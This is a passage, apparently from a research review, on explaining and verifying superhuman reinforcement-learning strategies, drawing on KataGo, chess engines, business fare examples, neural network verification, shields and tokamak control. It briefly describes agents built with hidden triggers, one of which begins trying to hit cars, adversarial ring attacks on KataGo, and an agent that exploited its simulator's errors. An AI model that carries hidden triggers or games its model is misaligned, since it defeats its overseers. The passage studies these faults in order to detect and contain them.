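The program can now give its answer in terms the manager uses every day. Cutting fares in the south instead of the north loses half a million on each route, or 1 million in total, whatever the rival does. But it makes the rival 50 percentage points less likely to enter the southern route. Since the rival's entry there would lose the company 3 million, the southern cut saves 1.5 million on average, for a net gain of half a million.

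Splitting a total into parts like this is called reward decomposition. Instead of one value for each action, the program learns a separate value for each part c of the reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The difference between two actions then splits into the same parts. *xSRL* (2024) uses two parts, one for the agent's task and one for the risk of breaking a safety constraint.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for another choice to be better. With everything else in the table unchanged, cutting fares in the north would be better if the chance that the rival then enters the southern route were below 53%. The manager may have information about the rival that isn't in the simulator. If the rival owns only one ship and can't get another, it won't enter the southern route whichever fares the company cuts, and the company earns 10 million by cutting fares in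 the north and 9 million in the south. The manager would then have a good reason to reject the advice, even without being able to judge the policy as a whole.

Comparing only the averages also misses a risk. After a cut in the south, the company earns 9 million in 80% of the runs and 6 million in the other 20%. After a cut in the north, it earns 10 million or 7 million. If the company has to repay a loan of 6.5 million out of these profits, the recommended cut in the south has a 20% chance of ruining it, while a cut in the north has none.

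The fourth requirement, a warning when the model's estimates are unreliable, is the hardest to meet. One method is to train several models of the rival on different samples of past data. If their estimates of the 70% figure range from 65% to 75%, the manager can trust it more than if they range from 10% to 90%. But models trained on similar data can give similar estimates that are all wrong, for example if no company in the data ever behaved like this rival. KataGo, too, estimated a high chance of winning through most of the games it lost to ring attacks. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, concludes that researchers know much less about whether chess programs can judge the reliability of their own analysis than about how people do it.

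The projected futures, like AlphaGo's estimates of its chance of winning, are calculated as if the program will make every later decision, but the manager may follow its first decision and then return to their own judgement. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that chess programs' evaluations often have limited practical value for human players. The simulation would be more useful if a model of the manager made the later decisions.

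### Predicting what an agent will do

Researchers often test an explanation by asking people to predict the agent. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants saw part of an agent's run, without knowing how it tended to behave, and predicted its next action. They then read an explanation and predicted again. With explanations from the paper's own method, which uses a language model, the odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high as with no explanation or with either of two other kinds of automatic explanation. Someone who would otherwise be right 30% of the time would then be right between 63% and 89% of the time. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between these explanations and ones written by human experts. Some of the gain over no explanation may come from thinking about the same run twice, but that can't explain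 the advantage over the other two automatic kinds.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used search-and-rescue maps with four agents and four tasks. In one part, participants saw a task fail, read which conditions the agents had not met, and made a prediction about a second map. They answered more questions correctly with these explanations than with a baseline that described each agent separately and left out how the agents depended on one another. The second map is useful because it tests whether people can apply an explanation to a new situation.

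However, people may predict a bad decision just as accurately as a good one. Andrulis and colleagues argue that prediction is a sufficient test only if the expert already understands the problem and can easily tell which action is right. They think it is much harder to make something like AlphaGo's move 37 predictable.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) came closer to testing whether people can find a fault. Researchers built driving agents that changed their behaviour after a trigger event, including one that began trying to hit other cars, and asked participants to identify the trigger. But only 13 people took part, 8 using an interactive system and 5 using a fixed summary of the agent's behaviour, which is too few to compare the two reliably.

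Some researchers also treat more trust as a benefit in itself. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised experiment with 70 people that tested whether explanations helped them find the causes of an agent's failures. One hypothesis was that explanations would increase their trust in the agent, but people who learn why an agent fails may have good reason to trust it less.

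### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

To test whether explanations improve people's decisions, researchers have to include some wrong advice. The clearest recent figures are for AI advice in general, not reinforcement learning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

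People made better decisions overall, but perhaps only because they accepted more advice and most of it was good. Taking both changes at face value, if a share r of the advice is correct, the share of right decisions changes by

$$4.7r - 2.3(1-r)$$

percentage points, which is a gain whenever more than about a third of the advice is correct. If 95% of it is correct, people accept about 4.5 more good recommendations in every 100 and catch about 0.1 fewer bad ones. That is worthwhile unless a bad recommendation does about 40 times as much harm as a good one does good. For a strategy with rare but ruinous mistakes, it could well do that much harm.

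Earlier research summarized in *Is That Clear?* (2026) also found that explanations can make people accept more advice, both correct and incorrect. It found that measures that make people stop and think can reduce overreliance, although users like them less. Users' ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation works.

It may help to tell the person why the advice could be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons to doubt a recommendation. Showing them only when a user's trust was high reduced overreliance by 10–23% in those situations and made final decisions 8–20% more accurate. Showing them all the time worked less well, and in one task high-trust users did worse than with no counter-explanations. For the ferry company, a counter-explanation might be that the recommendation depends on the rival having a second ship.

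People may also reject nearly all the advice they are given. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), a program called PHOLUS advised people during games of *Diplomacy*. Players who got advice on both their moves and their messages did slightly better than those who got none, but experienced players accepted only 6.4% of the suggested moves. This rate doesn't show whether the moves they accepted were the right ones.

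None of these experiments explained to specialists a strategy better than their own and then measured how well they could tell good advice from bad. The 270 participants in *xSRL*'s studies, for example, were students and people recruited online, and the agent's task was to navigate safely. Researchers can now supply parts of what Andrulis and colleagues asked for, but these studies don't refute their claim that explanations fall short at the level of strategy.

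### What Go professionals learned

Go professionals have been learning from superhuman programs for about ten years, mostly without explanations in words. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. To score each move, they had KataGo estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after KataGo's own best move, then subtracted the difference in percentage points from 100. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance and the player's gives 49%, the player's move scores 97.

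Average scores had changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017. Players also began to depart sooner from sequences seen in previous games. The researchers called a move novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in the data. Before superhuman programs, novel moves scored 0.61 points less than other moves on average. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, so novel moves then scored only 0.09 points less.

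Shin and colleagues conclude that memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the players' improvement. Scores rose even among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, and among replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices. The improvement extended to about move 50, although 99% of games had reached a sequence new to the data by move 21. But a whole board can be new while one corner still follows a memorised joseki, so memorisation may explain more than these tests suggest. KataGo also scored the moves, so players who learned to make the same mistakes as KataGo would score higher for them.

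The timing of the improvement is some evidence that the programs caused it, although a before-and-after comparison can't prove this. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 moves and found the largest gains early in the game, where uncertainty is highest. According to the review *Computers and chess masters*, they found that move quality stayed about the same until a free program came out in early 2017, a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained more. The review also reports a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean Army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly while their peers did. Players seem to have needed a program of their own to study with, rather than just watching AlphaGo win.

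Go players did not have to relearn everything. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examines 118,348 games between people, dating back to 1600, and focuses on the first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo, and no new family of openings appeared. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI advanced professionals' knowledge but reduced the diversity of their play. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because players can all abandon the old sequences for the same new ones.

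### Playing more complicated games

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fights on a board depend on one another. They treated each group of stones and each disputed area as a node in a network. They then added a stone at random, had KataGo re-estimate who would end up owning what, and repeated this with other random stones. The link between two nodes was strong if they were close together and the added stones affected both. The "strategic tension" of a position is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which is high when one move can affect many fights. For ten groups, the tension is w if they form five separate pairs with links of strength w, and 9w if every group is linked to every other at that strength.

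In top professional games, tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, began to rise in 2008, peaked in 2016–2019, and then settled above its old level. General improvement can't easily explain the increase, because higher-ranked players' games have less tension. Beginners' games have the most, because of crowded, unplanned fights.

AI is a plausible cause of the peak, but the rise began eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early part with the first fairly strong Go programs, such as Crazy Stone, but their only evidence is the timing. The title's claim that people learned to "handle" complexity is also slightly overstated. Professionals now enter more complicated positions, but in balanced positions, people's error rate still rises steadily through the late middle of the game, whereas strong programs' error rate seems to stay low.

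### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played KataGo three times in Seoul, starting each game with two black stones already on the board. According to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, this handicap is worth about 18 points, and Shin chose it because he thought he couldn't win an even game and would be the favourite with three stones. Shin had five hours, then 30 seconds a move, and KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

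The Korea Times reports that Shin Jin-seo had studied KataGo for months. In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of his corner stones. Shin thought the move might have been a mistake worth about one point, but it made his past month's preparation useless, and he resigned after 245 moves.

In the second game, he steered into one of the long joseki that players have learned from programs. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, he followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for complications. He had planned to avoid fighting, but he later cut a large white group in two and won by 4.5 points. In the third game, he concentrated on territory and won by 11.5.

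He started about 18 points ahead, so KataGo gained roughly 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third. It may therefore have outplayed him even in the games it lost, although a player who is ahead may give up points to stay safe.

The broadcast showed Shin Jin-seo with a 99% chance of winning at the start of each game. But he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with a two-stone handicap, according to International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. The 99% figure applies if a program plays the rest of the game from his position.

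Three games are too few to show how strong he is against KataGo with this handicap. A player who wins only 30% of such games would still win at least two out of three 22% of the time. Assuming the games are independent, a 2–1 result is compatible with any true win rate from about 9% to 99%. He said he couldn't claim to beat KataGo consistently with two stones. The match also doesn't show how much his months of study helped, since nobody knows how he would have done without them. In the second game, though, he did use what he had learned, by playing a long sequence from memory.

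### An engine to question

A Go player who doubts one of KataGo's moves can try another. Within seconds, the program shows its reply, the likely continuation, and the change in the chance of winning and the expected margin. Go professionals therefore had little explanation in words, but they could get a contrastive explanation of any move as often as they liked. That covers most of what Andrulis and colleagues ask for, except a reliable warning when the program is in a situation it handles badly. The four chess grandmasters whom Schut and colleagues taught also learned from lines of play rather than words.

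Go players can also return to the same position and try something else, and they find out who won within hours. The ferry company's manager gets one result, two years later, and can't go back to see what the other fare cut would have done. A bad result may be due to the advice, bad luck or higher fuel prices, and by the time the manager has seen enough results to tell which, the rival may have changed its strategy.

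The manager could try out moves in the simulator as freely as a Go player does with KataGo. But KataGo works out each line of play from the exact rules of Go, whereas the simulator relies on a guess about how the rival will react. If the guess is wrong, a manager who practises with the simulator will learn to expect reactions that the real rival doesn't have.

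## Establishing reliability without a full explanation

The ferry company's manager can't fully test the recommended fare cut, and an explanation based on a doubtful simulator does little to show whether the cut would work. The manager could still have good reason to accept the advice if something else made it reliable. People have debated this mainly in medicine and criminal justice, where programs already give advice whose reasoning their users can't follow.

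### London and Rudin on opaque tools

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors may rely on an opaque program if careful tests show that it is accurate. In his view, medicine has always worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Relying on plausible explanations has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because a theory of cancer implied that this would prevent recurrence. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London thinks that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would harm patients too.

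London's conditions are that hospitals use a program only for the task it was tested on, look for situations in which it stops working, compare it with current practice in a trial, and keep auditing it afterwards. In a well-known example, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Critics see this as a reason to want readable models. London replies that the network was right about how patients fare under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it for the different question of who needs intensive care.

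In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models people can read from the start. A separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the model. She also disputes that readable models are less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately on data from one Florida county. The long form is also easy to fill in wrongly. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

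For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests banning opaque models wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. Her weaker proposal is that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states a stricter version of the ban, which would require the user of an opaque model to prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. The paper's prediction that this would keep opaque models out of nearly all such decisions is plausible, because failing to find a readable model doesn't prove that none exists.

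London and Rudin both wrote mostly about predictions, and their arguments are harder to apply to strategic problems. London's argument for relying on an opaque system requires a trial. A hospital can run one on thousands of patients, with no opponent who changes tactics in response to the doctors. A company planning a single takeover can't run such a trial, so London's argument doesn't justify following an opaque plan.

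Rudin's argument requires a readable strategy that is equally strong. AlphaZero beat a version of Stockfish that used human-written evaluation rules, and *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) notes that Stockfish itself has used only a neural network for evaluation since version 16.1. So readable rules seem to make a chess engine somewhat weaker. Rudin says she has not yet come across a high-stakes problem that needs a fully opaque model, but she allows that there could be one.

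Some philosophers defend a more general version of London's view, called computational reliabilism, under which a person is justified in accepting a program's output if the program is reliable. According to *Beyond transparency* (2025), reliability takes more than a good record. The program must tend to be right over an appropriate range of cases, if and when they occur. KataGo had an excellent record but did not tend to be right about rings of stones. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that the theory doesn't settle when a doctor should defer to a program. Which of the two is more reliable may depend on whether they are compared over the whole population, one local community or patients with one disease.

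*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* takes a middle position, arguing that even approximate explanations can make doctors and programs more accurate together and help doctors justify their decisions. The experiments on advice described earlier give some reason for caution about the first benefit, since people may become more accurate just by accepting more advice that is mostly right.

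For the hardest strategic problems, neither a proper trial nor an equally strong readable model is available. But people can sometimes guarantee something narrower about a policy without understanding it. Andrulis and colleagues mention building in safety constraints as one way to do this.

### Proving a property of the network

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs, and a property that the output should have for every input in that region. It proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. A proof covers every input in the region, so it is not subject to the statistical limits of testing.

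Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and the output y = h₁ + h₂. A verifier has to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so adding their maxima shows only that y is at most 2. But if the verifier splits the input range at 0, one neuron is always 0 in each half, so y is at most 1, which proves the claim.

Splitting also makes verification slow. With 300 such neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero neurons, a number with 91 digits. The best verifiers calculate tight bounds on the outputs, so they can handle large parts of the region without splitting them further.

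Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far this now reaches. The competition had 13 verifiers and 30 sets of tasks, up from 8 teams and 25 sets in the previous year's event, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The best verifier settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This 94% doesn't carry over to networks in general, because the people who propose the tasks also choose how hard they are. The tasks differ enormously in the size of the network and of the region:

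| Task in 2026 | Parameters in the network | Region to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small simulated quadrotor | 275 | Bands of states with 6 inputs |
| Safety of simple control systems | 1,000–4,000 | The whole bounded state space, with 2–6 inputs |
| Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 inputs |
| Image recognition, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | One image, with each colour value changed by at most 1/255 |
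| Image recognition, VGG16 | 138 million | One image, with changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

Of the entries in this table, the ACAS Xu networks are the closest to a policy that someone might want to use. Each has 300 neurons and chooses one of five turn advisories. When researchers first verified these networks, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. But the 2026 competition allowed less than two minutes for each proof. AlphaZero's chess network produces over 1,000 times as many activations as an ACAS Xu network has neurons.

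VGG16 is far larger, but verifiers can work on it because the region they check is a single image with small changes. Checking small changes wouldn't help much in chess, where no position lies between having a bishop and not having one. A useful region for a game would be something like "all Go positions with a ring of stones", which contains an enormous number of very different boards.

Even small regions can be too hard to verify. In a separate test of 60,000 properties of image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their input images, the best verifier failed to finish 5% of the properties within 1,000 seconds each. For one network, it failed to finish 14%.

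A policy also needs more than a correct answer to each single question, because its actions determine which situation comes next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) stresses that correctness depends on this loop between policy and environment. One solution is to find a set S of safe states that the policy never leaves:

$$s \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\pi(s)) \in S$$

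Here π(s) is the action that the policy takes in state s, and f gives the next state. If the system starts in S, it never leaves. The verifier has to check only one step ahead, but for every state in S. The competition's control tasks are of this kind, and none has more than six inputs. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, write that exact methods become difficult with large state spaces and deeper networks. They instead train the controller together with the mathematical certificate that proves its behaviour, which makes the controller easier to verify. This limits which controllers the training can produce, and it does not help with a policy that has already been trained for strength.

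The proof also applies only to the model of the environment. In the quadrotor task, f is a small network trained to imitate how a quadrotor moves, so a proof could hold for f but fail for the real quadrotor. Verifiers also have bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one verdict that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner gave one such verdict, and an unfinished new entrant gave 955.

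### Blocking one action at a time

A shield is a run-time safeguard that checks each action before the policy carries it out. It needs a rule, the current state, and a model of what each action can lead to.

Suppose a drone must stay at or above 100 metres, and once a second its policy can raise or lower its vertical speed by 2 metres per second or leave it unchanged. The drone is at 118 metres and descending at 6 metres per second. The policy proposes descending at 8. This would take the drone to 110 metres, which the rule allows, but even if it then slowed as quickly as possible, it would drop another 6, 4 and 2 metres and end up at 98. The shield therefore blocks the action. It would allow the drone to keep descending at 6 metres per second, because the drone would then be at 112 metres and could still level off at 106.

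If the model is correct and the drone starts in a safe state, the drone never breaks the rule, whatever action the policy outputs. This holds for a network of any size, even if the policy is superhuman, badly trained or under attack.

But this model leaves out wind. If gusts push the drone down by an extra 2 metres every second, continuing at 6 metres per second takes it to 110 metres, and even the fastest recovery then takes it to 104, 100 and 98 metres. A shield that allowed for such gusts would have made the drone slow down immediately. To be safe in stronger wind, the shield has to be more cautious on every flight, including calm ones.

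An opponent makes this worse, because an action is safe only if it is safe after every possible reply. The rule may also forbid the moves that make a superhuman policy worth having. A chess rule against giving up the queen for less valuable pieces would be easy to write, but it would have blocked AlphaZero's sacrifice of a queen for a knight and a bishop.

### Handing control to something simpler

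A shield corrects single actions, while a fallback controller takes over completely. Engineers keep a simple, well-understood controller ready and define a boundary at which a monitor switches to it. If they can prove that the simple controller recovers from every state up to the boundary, the whole system is safe without any proof about the learned policy. The boundary has to leave enough room for the time the switch takes.

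The ferry company could do something like this with its cash. It never wants to have less than 1 million. Its fallback is to return to the old fares, and it expects to need three months before this stops any losses. It thinks it can lose at most 0.4 million a month, and it checks its accounts once a month, so it may lose another 0.4 million before it notices a problem. It therefore has to switch whenever a check finds less than

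$$1 + 3\times 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.6 \text{ million}$$

Now the rival starts a price war, and the company loses 0.8 million a month. It had just over 2.6 million at the last check, so it has 1.8 million at the next one. It returns to the old fares, and three months later it is 0.6 million in debt. The arithmetic was right, but the limit of 0.4 million was a guess about the rival. The company has no law for predicting what a competitor will do that is comparable to the physics a drone's engineers use to work out how far it can fall in a second.

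The fallback must also be able to handle the situation it takes over. A strong human who took over from KataGo in the middle of a complicated fight might well lose a position that KataGo would have won. A superhuman strategy may lead to many such positions, and the simpler player is not a safe choice in them. The company may face a similar problem if it goes back to its old fares, since those worked before the rival had reacted to the new ones.

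### Looking for contradictions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a way to test superhuman programs without knowing the right answers. Testers choose inputs whose right answers must be related in a certain way, then check whether the program's answers are related the same way. If a chess program gives two equivalent positions values of 0.6 and −0.1, at least one value is wrong, though nobody can tell which. The two errors must add up to at least 0.7, so at least one of them is 0.35 or more.

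Researchers applied four checks to the chess engine Leela. Its evaluation of a position shouldn't change when White and Black swap places, or when a player makes the only legal move. If the position has no pawns or castling, the evaluation also shouldn't change when the board is rotated or reflected. It should hardly change when a player makes the move Leela recommends. Leela ran 400 search simulations per position and gave values from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

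| Check | Positions | Values differ by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| After the recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| After the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| White and Black swapped | 400,000 | 0.01% | Less than 0.01% |

Leela was consistent most of the time, but 0.03% of 400,000 positions is still about 120 serious contradictions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate. A novice who couldn't judge the position could still tell from the two numbers that something was wrong.

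Running eight times as many simulations reduced the number of failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. Stockfish also failed checks of all four kinds. Hu and colleagues mention an earlier study that also found inconsistencies in Stockfish, and a later one that repeated it with deeper searches and found the program much more consistent. These contradictions may therefore be partly due to short searches, unlike KataGo's weakness, which persisted at ten million visits per move.

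Testing random positions also understates the problem. Fluri and colleagues searched for failures deliberately, as in the attacks on KataGo. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions where Leela's evaluations are most inconsistent. With 1,600 simulations, the share of positions whose evaluation changed by more than 0.75 when rotated or reflected rose from 0.01% among random positions to as much as 0.2% with the search.

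A program can pass every consistency check and still be wrong if it makes the same error each time. For example, KataGo's false confidence during ring attacks would presumably have been the same on a rotated board.

Training a program to pass the known checks may not make it consistent in general either. Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on forecasts, telling it to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but serious contradictions between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. They call this a small bit of evidence, but it matters because developers can only train against a limited list of checks.

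Valid checks are also harder to find outside games. The symmetries of chess follow from its rules. For the ferry company, even the rule that more cash never worsens its prospects isn't strictly true, because a rival that sees the extra cash may expect a long price war and start one first. The checks that remain can still expose a bad simulator. For example, renaming the two routes shouldn't change the advice.

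### Checking the answer instead of the program

People can sometimes check what a program produced without understanding how it did so. If a learning program finds a strange new procedure for sorting five different numbers by comparing them, people can run it on all 120 possible orders. If it works on every one, it is correct. Similarly, a small proof checker can confirm that each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones, whether a person or a network wrote the proof. The checker can't confirm that the theorem is the one people wanted, so someone still has to read the statement carefully.

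Some claims come without evidence that others can check. Adding up the distances of a delivery route can confirm that it is shorter than 500 km, but not that it is the shortest possible. The same problem applies to verifiers' results. The competition's organisers confirm a counterexample by running that input through the network. A verdict that no counterexample exists is much harder to confirm, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring verifiers to supply a proof as a long-term goal.

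A chess player can verify a forced checkmate in three moves by going through every legal reply. If Black has about 30 replies each time, there are about 900 lines to check, and White must have a winning answer in each. Move 37 was not supported by an exhaustive check like this, and most strategic recommendations aren't either.

### Why these methods stop short of strategy

All of these methods need a precise statement of what must hold. For example, a computer can check in any state whether the drone is above 100 metres, but "this campaign plan is sound" is not precise enough to check this way.

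Almost no plan would count as sound if it had to turn out at least as well as the present plan whatever the opponent did. If a ferry company cut its fares in the south, for example, its rival could start selling tickets below cost, at ruinous expense to itself, and the cut might then do worse than the old fares. The definition could cover only the rival's likely replies, but someone would have to decide which replies are likely, and the proof would then depend on the same model of the rival that the company's manager doubted in the first place.

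The rules of Go clearly define success and every legal reply. But proving that KataGo wins from a given position whatever the opponent does would mean checking far too many lines of play, except near the end of a game. In business or war, nobody can list every possible reply, because an opponent may do something the modeller never thought of.

The methods can still limit the harm. The earlier example had 10 discoveries, worth 1 unit each, and 2 blunders. Suppose a spending cap or a fallback limits the loss from each blunder to 3 units, but also blocks 2 of the discoveries. Accepting the rest then brings 8 − 6 = 2 units, compared with 1 unit under the experts' veto. The organisation still can't tell which moves are blunders, but the losses are small enough for it to try them and find out. This works only for losses that someone can cap, which excludes many of the worst ones, such as those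 from starting a war.

### What regulators ask for

Aviation regulators have partly turned these methods into requirements. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems and reinforcement learning for later. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and monitor whether the system stays within them. They also have to provide explanations suited to the people who need them. But EASA accepts that it may not always be possible to explain a system's workings in enough detail, and asks applicants to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as with a backup. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on a first set of formal specifications for trustworthy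 AI.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. They have concentrated on models that finish learning before they enter service, so that the aircraft uses the same version the developers assessed.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapon systems and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, it must fall back to stopping or asking them for further input. The directive also calls for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. This requirement is the closest to the strategic problem, but testers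 can include only the countermeasures that they or their simulated adversaries come up with. Because the directive is about weapons, it would largely not apply to a program that only recommends a campaign plan to a general.

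## Learned strategies in use outside games

Several organisations have used learned policies without fully explaining them or proving them reliable. Engineers have let such policies control the plasma in fusion experiments, balloons in the stratosphere and a fighter jet in mock combat, and Google has used one to lay out its chips. Military researchers have trained agents to plan battles, but their published results come from simulation. These cases offer some evidence on a suggestion by Andrulis and colleagues that poor explainability may be one reason why so few superhuman strategies had been used outside games.

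### Holding a plasma in shape

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields keep plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, away from the walls. A tall plasma holds its heat better than a round one, but if it drifts slightly up or down, the drift grows, and the plasma can hit the wall within milliseconds. Engineers usually prevent this with several PID controllers, which use simple formulas to correct an error based on its size, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing. They have to redesign much of this system for each new plasma shape.

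In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced the magnetic controllers on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, with one neural network. Ten thousand times a second, the network received 92 magnetic and electrical measurements, along with the desired shape and current of the plasma, and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils. It was trained on 5,000 copies of a simulator running at once, usually for one to three days. The reward at each step was between 0 and 1, depending on how close the plasma was to its targets, with a large penalty for exceeding operating limits.

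The researchers took two precautions against errors in the simulator. They varied properties such as the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance between training runs without giving the network the values, so it had to learn to cope with all of them. They also ended a run and applied a penalty when it entered conditions the simulator was known to represent badly. The agent therefore learned to avoid the simulator's errors, unlike the *Doom* agent, which had learned to exploit those in its model.

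The network then controlled the real plasma without further training. In the basic test, the average error in the plasma's outline was 0.75 cm, within the 2 cm target. The same method produced several shapes that physicists are studying, and held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200-millisecond test. Holding two plasmas at once was new on TCV, but Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably have done it too, with much more design work. Georgescu (2022), in *Machine learning helps control tokamak plasmas*, also notes that traditional control can produce such shapes. The experiment therefore showed that learning could save design work, but didn't show that it could control plasmas in ways existing methods can't.

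When the researchers required the network only to maintain the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. It also drove the current with varying combinations of coils that conventional designs use for separate jobs. A plasma physicist can easily see why the rounder shape helps, so that strategy doesn't fully count as non-intuitive.

An error had limited consequences because a conventional controller started each experiment and handed over to the network at a set time, and the whole experiment lasted only a second or two. The discount factor was 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 decisions, as in the earlier example of the simulation lemma. Here, 100 decisions took a hundredth of a second, and the network received new measurements before each one. It could correct many small errors before they added up, although a few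 quantities stayed slightly off target throughout.

Researchers fairly often lose control of the plasma in tokamak experiments. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 recent experiments on the team's machine in China ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. The machine survived these, but the paper warns that an uncontrolled vertical drift can threaten a tokamak's structure.

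### From one tokamak to others

Researchers have since improved the method and tried it elsewhere. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) addresses three drawbacks that had limited the method's use: good rewards were hard to write, small errors persisted and training took a long time. In a simple simulated task, a stricter reward cut the average error in shape from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. In a harder task, using a stricter reward from the start nearly doubled the average error in the feature it was meant to improve, because the untrained network hardly ever earned any reward. Starting with a lenient reward and then making it stricter cut that error by 57%. In both tasks the researchers knew exactly what they wanted, but they still had to experiment to find a reward that would produce it.

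*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller tested on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. When the heating was stronger than in the case used for training, the centre of the plasma stayed in place, but its outer edge moved much closer to the wall. Later controllers, trained with temperatures and densities measured in real experiments, kept the overall error in shape within 1.5 cm. The researchers could measure and correct the first controller's weakness, whereas KataGo's had stayed hidden for years.

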